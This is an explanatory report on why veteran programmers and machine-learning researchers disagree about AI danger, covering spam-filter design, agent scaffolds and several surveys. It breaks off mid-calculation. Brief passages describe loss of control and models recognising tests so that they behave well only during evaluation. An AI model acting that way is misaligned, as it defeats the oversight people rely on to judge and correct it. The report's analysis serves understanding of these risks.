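# Why veteran software engineers and machine-learning researchers often disagree about AI danger

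## What does each group build, and which danger is in dispute?

Software engineers and machine-learning researchers often seem to disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Many veteran programmers answer warnings about AI by saying that it is just buggy software. Some prominent machine-learning researchers warn that people could lose control of AI systems, or that such systems could cause human extinction. Neither profession agrees internally, and many people belong to both. Some of the disagreement may come from what the two groups build, and some certainly comes from the word "danger", which people use for several different things.

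### Two ways to build a spam filter

A spam filter takes an email and decides whether it is junk. One way to build such a filter is to write down what junk looks like. SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers run, works largely this way, and Apache's *Writing and Testing New Rules*, a guide for the people who maintain it, gives this practice rule:

```
header LOCAL_DEMONSTRATION_SUBJECT  Subject =~ /\btest\b/i
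score  LOCAL_DEMONSTRATION_SUBJECT  0.1
```

The first line names the rule and tells the program to look in the subject line for the whole word "test", in upper or lower case. The second adds 0.1 to the message's score if the word is there. A working filter has many such rules. As O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. SpamAssassin Rules* explains, the program adds up the scores of all the rules that match and treats the message as spam if the total passes a certain threshold. A person wrote each rule, and anyone who knows the notation can read it. If a customer's email ends up in the junk folder, the programmer can list the rules that matched, find the one that caused the error and change it.

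The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules like these before he gave up on them. They worked very well at first. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reported that searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were harder to catch, because each time he made the rules stricter, they also flagged more legitimate messages. For most people, losing a real email is much worse than seeing a piece of spam.

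So he collected two piles of mail, about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and wrote a program that counts how often each word occurs in each pile. From the counts the program works out a number for each word, roughly the chance that a message containing it is spam:

p = s / (s + 2h)

Here s is the number of times the word occurs in the spam pile, divided by the number of spam messages, and h is the same figure for the legitimate pile. Graham added the 2 by trial and error, to bias the filter towards letting mail through, and he kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99. For example, a word that turned up 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate ones would get a p of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0025), or about 0.95.

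When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose numbers are farthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence. It multiplies the fifteen numbers together, then subtracts each number from 1 and multiplies those results together. It divides the first product by the sum of the two products. In Graham's mail, "sex" scored 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message with both words and no other evidence got a combined 99.97%. The filter treated anything above 90% as spam. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones.

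Graham wrote the counting, the formula and a handful of constants, and he sorted the mail into piles. The program calculated from those piles, without Graham specifying it, that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic word. He could read both the program, which would be the same whoever's mail it ran on, and the resulting table of words and numbers, which determines most of the filter's behaviour. Some of the filter's mistakes come from the table too. Although the program had no errors, one advertisement got through because it contained "perl" and "python", the names of programming languages that came up constantly in Graham's ordinary mail.

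A person who looks up "madam" in Graham's table and sees 0.99 can guess that the number comes from messages that begin "Dear Sir or Madam". The trained models inside today's AI products are much harder to read. Developers make them by deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how data pass through layers of connected nodes, and how an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes a mistake in training. A large model has billions of weights, and none is labelled with its purpose. Someone could read every weight and still have little idea what the model will do with a given request. Researchers have tools for looking inside, but according to the report, experts still understand the inner workings poorly. Whether anyone can repair such a model as a programmer repairs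 a rule is a separate dispute.

### A trained model inside ordinary code

Users of an AI product never deal with the weights alone. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has to build code around each model before testing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this code the scaffold. It gives the model tools and manages the back and forth. In a coding agent (an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself), the loop runs roughly like this. Ordinary code sends the user's request to the model, which returns text. If the text contains a command, the code runs it and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the job is finished or the agent reaches a limit.

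Programmers write the loop, the limit, the list of permitted tools and the log, and other programmers can read them. The model's weights determine which command to run next. Both parts can fail. METR's staff often have to restart their tests because the system that runs the tasks has broken, a problem any programmer will recognise.

"AI is software" is therefore true but incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI systems as software programmes that learn patterns from data. Later in the same chapter, it contrasts deep learning with software engineering because deep learning models learn from data and do not rely on hand-written instructions. A programmer and a machine-learning researcher could each cite the chapter to support their view.

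### Who belongs to which profession

A software engineer, or programmer, designs, writes and maintains programs. A machine-learning researcher studies or develops ways for computers to learn from data, and usually publishes papers about them. An AI safety researcher works mainly on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers are also machine-learning researchers, but some come from other fields, and one group's views don't necessarily represent the other's.

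In practice, the two jobs overlap more than these definitions suggest. Machine-learning engineers build the software that trains models and delivers them to users, and could belong to either group. Researchers at AI companies write production code, and they now do it largely through agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of work inside the company, describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at a time, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. By October, those agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That figure measures activity and is little evidence of the work's quality, and the researchers complained of "AI slop".

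The work of programmers outside the laboratories has changed in the same way. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI, wrote in September 2026 that AI now writes practically all of the code at many companies, and that these companies still need human engineers. A working programmer may spend more hours a day watching a trained model make mistakes than a researcher who proves theorems about learning. Job titles are a poorer guide to what a person has seen than they were ten years ago, which limits any comparison of the two professions.

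"Veteran" means ten years or more of professional work. Experience matters here because "it's just buggy software" is usually an intuition rather than a worked-out theory, and an intuition is more credible when it draws on more cases. Someone who has spent twenty years watching systems crash, run late and fall short of what was advertised deserves more attention than a recent graduate with the same opinion. For comparison, the skilled professionals whom METR pays to attempt its test tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average.

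ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A programmer who reaches ten years of experience in December 2026 will have spent about the first six without any such system, and one who reaches thirty years will have spent about the first twenty-six without one. Machine-learning veterans have a milder version of the same problem, since they learned much of their trade on models far smaller than today's.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

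Suppose three people each say that AI is dangerous.

The first, a hospital programmer, means that an AI assistant may invent a drug dose and a tired doctor may believe it. This is an **accident**, in which a system fails and somebody gets hurt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the failures current systems sometimes show. It adds that agents are riskier because they act by themselves, which leaves people less time to step in.

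The second works in computer security and complains that criminals have the same tools as everyone else. This is **misuse**, in which a person uses the system to do harm. The report cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. This danger grows as the system works better, while the danger that worries the hospital programmer shrinks.

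The third, a machine-learning researcher, means that a future system might pursue aims that nobody intended, and that people might be unable to correct it. This is **loss of control**, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The report's evidence stops before December 2025, and it concluded that the systems of that time could not pose this risk. It also found that they were improving in relevant abilities and that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

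More testing would help the hospital, and limiting access would help against the criminals. Neither would reassure the third speaker much, because a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests.

The report classifies both unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions" and puts malicious use in a separate category. This supports the view that loss of control is another kind of software failure, but it does not establish whether the remedies for ordinary failures would work on loss of control.

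Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes human extinction, by any route. Some surveys also include outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power to decide its own future. People usually have loss of control in mind, but misuse could in principle also cause extinction, for example if someone used AI to make a biological weapon.

People can also disagree about which danger a particular event is an example of. In September 2026, after a summer of hacking incidents involving AI models, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender discussed the incidents in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argued that the incidents resulted from poor security, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from the companies to their products. On their reading, these were accidents caused by company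 negligence. Someone who takes the word "rogue" seriously would count them as early, small cases of loss of control.

The two professions disagree mostly about this third danger. A programmer who calls AI buggy already accepts the first. Someone can also doubt that AI is advancing quickly and still worry about losing control of it. Narayanan sees no sign that superintelligence is close, but he warns that human control could break down in a closed loop, where AI systems improve AI systems without people in the process, and he wants regulators to target that loop.

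### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The most common measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the people needed. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent runs. Most of the tasks are self-contained pieces of software, machine-learning or security work whose answers a computer can check.

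In March 2025 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best models could complete tasks about 50 minutes long. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot had shown the length of tasks doubling every four months, and the November update, which added far longer and more open-ended tasks, found some abilities still growing exponentially. In October OpenAI published new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check.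 The Rundown AI reported that the company's agents also finished 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though staff may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Work that depends on judgement lags behind. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

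## What do machine-learning researchers say about the danger?

Many of the figures that people quote about machine-learning researchers come from two surveys. In one, half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only 3% named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future) as their biggest worry. The two teams asked very different questions, so both results could be true of the same people.

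### The 2023 survey and its 5%

Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers four times for the research group AI Impacts, starting in 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, explains how the 2023 round worked. Her team looked for everyone who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and emailed the roughly 20,000 people whose addresses they could find. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents and sent many reminders, and 2,778 people answered, about 15% of those invited.

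Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person got one of three versions of the question at random.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 5% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% |

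The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If five people say 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, their median is 5%, even though they disagree widely. A median of 5% therefore means that about half the researchers surveyed said 5% or more, not that they agreed on 5%. Grace points out that individual answers vary so much that most must be fairly inaccurate.

The median in the last row of the table is 10%, twice the median in the first row. This is odd, because if people lose control of AI and humanity dies out as a result, then AI has caused human extinction, so the probability in the last row can't be higher than the probability in the first. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version of the question. Perhaps naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly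 small shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%. Whatever the explanation, the difference between 5% and 10% here is too unreliable to support any conclusions.

The question counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so newspapers overstated the result when they reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace lists this combination among the survey's weaknesses. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total probability.

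AI Impacts also asked everyone about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median answer was again 5%. According to DailyAI, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents agreed far more about nearer dangers, with 86% concerned about deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people).

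### Did the wording or the sample produce the 5%?

Some of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited disliked the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their objections soon after the results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people already convinced of the risk. Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, an assumption that not every researcher accepts.

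That assumption can raise the reported risk. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do, puts the chance of catastrophe by that route at 2.5%. Reporting the 5% alone would double their estimate. But the objection applies only to questions that contain the assumption, such as the one about extremely bad outcomes. The three versions in the table refer to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so respondents can account for the chance that such machines are never built.

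Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how humanity would die out, or the date or level of ability of the AI responsible. This seems right, and it limits what the answers can be used for, since an engineer assessing a bridge would want to know which part might break. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and Scientific American noted that AI Impacts did not ask them to back up their predictions.

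Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was more concerned with who had answered the survey. AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that the survey had attracted junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Other critics pointed out that some of AI Impacts' money came from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

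Grace's reply deals with two kinds of missing answer, and it is much stronger on one of them, people who might have started the survey and given up in disgust at the extinction questions. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, and AI Impacts calculated the worst case for the rest. If 100 people start and the 5 least worried leave, the median for all 100 falls at about the 47th percentile of the remaining 95 answers. The answer at that position was still a 5% chance, and it stayed the same when Grace assumed that another 5% of people, again the least worried, had skipped the question.

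The other missing answers are those of the 85% who never took part, and this kind of arithmetic can't make up for them. If half of the 2,778 respondents said 5% or more, that is about 1,400 of the 20,000 people invited, or 7%. Strictly speaking, the survey establishes the views of that 7% but not those of most other invitees.

The non-respondents probably aren't wildly different, though. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to respond on that basis. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so safety campaigners can't have dominated the sample. Grace also found that the median answer was still 5% among people who had given the subject little or very little thought.

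This last finding rules out the idea that the number came from people already committed to worrying about AI. It also gives Dietterich some support, since a person who can barely remember thinking about a question is unlikely to have analysed it. Grace argues that the survey disproves the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Answers from 1,400 people are enough to show that, and she doesn't claim that the figures are reliable forecasts.

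### A millionfold difference from a change of format

An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), discussed by AI Impacts, raises a harder problem. They gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The answers were nearly a million times lower. A drop that large would turn an estimate of 5% into about 1 in 15 million, a risk most people would ignore.

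Grace gives several reasons to doubt that people asked for a percentage write "5%" just to mean "unlikely". Somebody whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave answers well above 5%, and they are unlikely to have all meant something tiny. She knows of only one case where this effect has appeared. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers, though one might expect reflection to lower an inflated guess.

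The point about reflection is her best one, but people who find an idea silly tend to stop thinking about it, so those who have thought about it a lot are partly the people who found it plausible to begin with. In the "1 in X" version, the list of freak accidents may pull answers down, just as a percentage scale pulls them up. The experiment does show that at least some people have no stable number in their heads, and the 5% should be read with that in mind.

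### What researchers name when nobody prompts them

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. They object to treating researchers as people with "privileged access" to the future.

The team collected the names of people listed as authors on AI papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. They received 4,260 usable responses. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The usable responses represent 4.3% of the people invited, less than a third of the rate for AI Impacts' 2023 survey.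 Anyone who dismisses the 2023 survey because 85% of the people invited didn't respond should be at least as wary of this one.

Its sample was also broader, including scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so relatively few answers came from the companies building the most advanced systems.

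Members of the team read the 3,718 replies to the open question and sorted them into categories by hand, with up to three categories for one reply. No worry came close to a majority:

| Category | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Poor performance, such as invented facts | 4.0% |
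| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

One of the people in the bottom row wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Some AI researchers also make the argument usually associated with veteran programmers, though few gave it in answer to this question.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that the media and governments give existential risk. The number is low, but the team's choice of categories made it lower. They counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but put a reply about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment (1.0%). AI Impacts had deliberately combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. A worry that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready" went under safety (1.6%). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across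 most kinds of mental work. Adding existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, safety, and "advanced AI" (2.0%) gives 12%. That is a generous upper limit, because some replies counted in more than one category and some had nothing to do with catastrophe.

The UCL team found that nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Even with a generous count of replies about loss of control, researchers were about twice as likely to mention these uses as to mention AI acting beyond anyone's control. The team's main finding therefore still holds, though less strongly than "only 3%" suggests.

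About 87% of the researchers the team surveyed thought that AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Researchers and the public disagreed mainly about how much good AI would do. They largely agreed about which harms to expect, and both groups put disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime at the top of their lists.

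RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary for general readers, says the value of these answers lies in showing how researchers perceive risk, "not in their predictive power". That caution is sensible, because a survey of what worries people most can't show that extinction is unlikely, though the 3% is often used that way. Nor can a survey of probability estimates show that people worry about it.

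### One researcher in both surveys

A hypothetical medical-imaging researcher thinks AI will help doctors find many cancers earlier. She also thinks criminals are already using it to cheat old people out of their savings, and that this will get worse. When somebody asked her over lunch whether AI could end humanity, she said probably not, maybe one chance in twenty. Here is what she would tell each team of researchers.

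| Question | Her answer | The finding she adds to |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | Half of researchers say 5% or more |
| The one thing that worries her most | Criminals using it for fraud | Only 3% name existential risk |
| Benefits against risks | Benefits are greater | 87% see benefits as greater or equal |

Her three answers are honest and consistent with each other. She also wouldn't be unusual if both samples represented the same population. In that case, about 50 in every 100 researchers would give a probability of 5% or more, and at most 12 would name some form of catastrophic or uncontrolled AI as their main worry. At least 38 would therefore, like her, give a probability of 5% or more without naming it as their main worry.

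Someone who takes the number literally might say that she should worry more about extinction than about fraud. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths, far more than any wave of fraud would cause. She could answer that fraud is happening now and she knows what would reduce it, but she has no idea what to do about the end of humanity. People often worry more about near and manageable problems, such as the rent, than about heart disease, which will kill many of them.

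Or she might admit that she never meant the 5% very seriously. The real disagreement between the two surveys is over how seriously to take that number, and their results can't settle it. If the 5% is a considered belief, researchers are strangely calm about it, and their calm is poor evidence of safety. If they made it up on the spot, the open question gives a better picture of what they think. The evidence suggests that some researchers have thought hard and arrived at 5% or more, while many others haven't thought about it much.

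Another survey suggests that AI scientists often see both large dangers and large benefits in AI. Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and used a statistical method to group them by their patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, 9.5% were sceptical, and 28.8% showed no clear pattern in either direction. The study covered AI's effects on society in general, so "high risk" needn't mean extinction or anything like it.

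### Opinion in 2026

These surveys are getting old. The UCL team collected their answers in mid-2024, and AI Impacts collected theirs less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Grace ran her survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote her defence of the method in October 2025. A researcher who answered 5% or "misinformation" may well answer differently now.

There are signs of a shift towards concern. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. People can support building such tools without wanting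 to slow development yet. The list of signatories also includes only people who agree with the statement, and many employees of AI companies aren't researchers.

Then in November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. This goes well beyond the petition. But "slowing or stopping" covers everything from an extra month of testing to closing the laboratories, and respondents might favour either because of concerns about jobs or energy use. The result is about policy, so it can't be converted into a probability of extinction. Whether it marks a change of mind since 2024 depends on the sample, the response rate and the exact question, and the two older surveys show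 how much those can matter.

### Is "machine-learning researchers think AI is dangerous" fair?

It is fair to say that researchers consider AI dangerous if "dangerous" means that it can do serious harm. Hardly any UCL respondents said that nothing worried them. Researchers also seem willing to accept some restraint. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

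Half of the people who answered the AI Impacts survey gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance. In the UCL sample, 9% of researchers thought AI would do more harm than good, and about 3% had extinction at the front of their minds. It would be misleading to cite the AI Impacts result as evidence that most researchers hold either view, or to cite the 3% as proof that they dismiss the possibility of extinction.

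In surveys from 2023 and 2024, most machine-learning researchers expected AI to do at least as much good as harm and worried mainly about how people would use it. Many also thought a catastrophe was unlikely but possible. Only a minority of researchers answer such surveys, so the results may not represent the whole profession. The 2026 evidence suggests that more researchers now want the work to go slower, but it is much less informative about how likely they think a catastrophe is.

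## What do programmers say, and is the difference real?

Tens of thousands of programmers answer surveys about AI every year, but the questions are mostly about which tools they use and how well those tools work. None of the results below includes a figure for programmers comparable to the 5% that AI Impacts got from machine-learning researchers. The common view that engineers worry less than researchers therefore rests on little evidence: two surveys from 2018, some recent polls that are mainly about work, and one small study that put the same questions to people in universities, companies and safety research. In that study, people at universities and companies gave much the same answers, and only the safety researchers answered differently.

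### Excitement in 2018

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys its users every year. In 2018 it asked how they felt about the future of AI. About 73% said they were more excited about the possibilities than worried about the dangers, and 19% said the reverse. Stack Overflow also asked which aspect of advanced AI was most dangerous, and about 28% chose AI surpassing human intelligence.

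The survey's format may explain why that figure looks high for a profession with a reputation for dismissing the idea. People had only four answers to choose from (the others were algorithms making important decisions, changing ideas of fairness, and the automation of jobs), so random ticking would have given each one 25%. Someone who thought all four dangers trivial could still pick one. In the UCL survey of machine-learning researchers, which offered no list, 3.4% of replies mentioned existential risk. Almost all of the apparent eightfold gap between programmers' and researchers' worry about superhuman AI could come from this difference in format.

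Most of the people who answered in 2018 weren't veterans. Over half had five years or less of professional coding experience, and about three-quarters of the professionals were under 35. Stack Overflow also let people choose several job descriptions, including "data scientist or machine learning specialist", so its sample of developers overlapped with the machine-learning profession. Many of the junior developers from 2018 now have more than ten years of experience, and nobody knows how many of them are still excited about AI.

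The other old survey includes a comparison group. GovAI, an AI policy research group, surveyed 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it. Among people with programming experience, 45% supported it, compared with 23% of everyone else.

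Men and people with high incomes were also more supportive, and programmers are disproportionately male and well paid. But in GovAI's regression, programming experience still predicted support after accounting for sex, income and political party. So those factors probably don't fully explain the difference.

"Programming experience" is a loose category, though. About 36% of the sample must have had some for 45% and 23% to average out at 31%. Far fewer than a third of Americans write software for a living, so most of these people had presumably only dabbled or once taken a class. More than half of the group with programming experience did not support building the machines.

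Supporting a technology is also different from thinking it safe. In GovAI's data, the correlation between supporting AI and expecting a good outcome was 0.69, so expected outcome accounted for about half of the variation in support. Someone might expect AI to have terrible consequences and still want their own country to develop it first.

GovAI also compared the public's expectations for AI with those of AI researchers, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The public averaged −0.17. Researchers averaged 0.08, based on GovAI's conversion of their answers to AI Impacts' 2016 survey, so they were a little more hopeful. People with programming experience were more supportive of AI than people without it. The measures differ, but both researchers and programmers were more positive than the general population, and neither result suggests that researchers were especially fearful.

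### Jobs first, then the military

The most useful poll of current opinion is the State of Web Dev AI survey, which Sacha Greif runs alongside a long-standing survey on the programming language JavaScript. According to its introduction, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), 7,258 people responded, and developers who already use and care about AI were more likely to take part.

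Greif (2026) reported in May, in *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, that job loss was the general AI risk that concerned respondents most. Bos and Tolinski (2026) read out more of the chart in *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, an episode of their podcast for web developers. Military use came second at 45%, followed by environmental damage at 40%. Below those were "slop" (a flood of low-quality AI content), harm to people's ability to think, and the rising cost of the tools.

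Neither account lists loss of control or extinction among the leading answers. Greif brings up Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, as a joke, and says developers tend to think more about their next line of code than about doomsday. This fits the stereotype, but a question about people's main concerns can't show that programmers think the risk is negligible, just as the UCL question couldn't show that about researchers.

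The ranking may also be short-lived. Greif suspects that military use ranked high because the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news during the survey. If so, the same developers might have answered differently after the hacking incidents that followed in the summer.

Programmers put jobs first, whereas in the UCL survey malicious use led and the effect on jobs was some way behind. Programmers have an obvious reason to worry about jobs, since AI companies have aimed so many products at theirs. But one worry could reach 45% here only because respondents could choose several from a list, while UCL asked for just one, so the order of the items is more comparable than the percentages. Even the order depends on which items the organisers included.

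### Using it more and trusting it less

The same developers rely heavily on the systems they complain about. In Greif's survey, the average share of code that respondents produced with AI rose from 28% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. According to Bos and Tolinski, 72% called AI an integral part of their workflow. Their biggest complaint was hallucinations and inaccuracies, followed by code quality.

Stack Overflow had found a similar combination in larger samples. Use of AI tools among its respondents rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, according to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that in the next year's survey, of more than 49,000 developers, use was still growing while trust in the tools' output was falling.

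This is decent evidence that programmers who call AI "buggy" are speaking from experience, but much weaker evidence that AI is "just" buggy. A developer who has watched an agent call a function that doesn't exist has learned that the agent is unreliable, and may reasonably worry about accidents. The trust questions don't address whether a much more capable successor could escape human control.

JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, came closer to asking about society as a whole when its 2025 survey asked developers how they feel about AI's increasing role in it. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes their emotions as mixed. This is hard to compare with other findings because a person can be hopeful and anxious at once, and neither feeling converts into a probability.

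JetBrains writes in the same summary that developers' fears about AI "center on losing control". The developers were worried about losing control of their work, not about catastrophe, which is what the phrase would imply elsewhere in this report. The chart beneath it concerns AI in coding and software development, and the surrounding text is about code quality, security and feeling competent at one's job. Developers told JetBrains that they would hand over mundane tasks but prefer to stay in charge of creative and complex ones.

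Everyone in these samples chose to answer. JetBrains adjusted the 24,534 responses in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) for geography, employment, programming language and use of its own products, but warns that some bias may remain. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, as Our World in Data points out, so frequent visitors are the most likely to take part. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses, over a third fewer than the year before. If some of the missing respondents now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site, the survey has been losing the developers who use AI most.

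### Do veterans answer differently?

The "just buggy software" claim is usually about veterans, so the average developer is the wrong person to ask. Greif's survey recorded years of experience, and the published breakdowns show that more experienced developers produce a smaller share of their code with AI. FindTube's *This Chart Scares Me* (2026), a transcript of a developer's video about the results, reports that developers with up to four years of experience produced an average of 63% of their code with AI. The average was 51% for those with five to nine years, and it fell again for those with ten to twenty years and for those with more than twenty. About 17% of the juniors had AI write all their code, compared with less than 10% of every other group.

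In a June conference talk, *The State of AI for Web Development*, Greif (2026) also reported that juniors rely on AI more. Neither source breaks down the answers about risk by experience. Greif has data on both experience and views of risk for the same people, so he could check whether twenty-year veterans worry less about AI than beginners do.

Even then, a table of opinions by years of experience wouldn't be enough to explain the differences it showed. If veterans turned out to be less worried, the cause might be their decades of experience, or it might be that they use AI less and have seen less of what it can do. Less use could also go with more worry. In the same survey, according to FindTube's transcript, the developers who used AI least were the most inclined to think that relying on it makes people worse at their jobs. Perhaps they know something the heavy users don't, or perhaps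 they avoid AI because they already dislike it.

### The same statements in front of both groups

The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he approached had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here are four of the nine, with the average answer from each group:

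| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers | Share of everyone who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 | 43% |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 | 37% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 | 35% |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 | 77% |

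On the first statement, people in industry were 0.30 points more dismissive than academics. Averages from small groups move around by luck, and the standard error measures by how much. If two groups really held the same opinions, the gap between their averages would be smaller than one standard error about two times in three. Individual answers to this statement had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.19, and Field gives the group sizes as 18 people in industry, 73 academics and 10 safety researchers. For industry and academics, this gives

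standard error = 1.19 × √(1/18 + 1/73) ≈ 0.31

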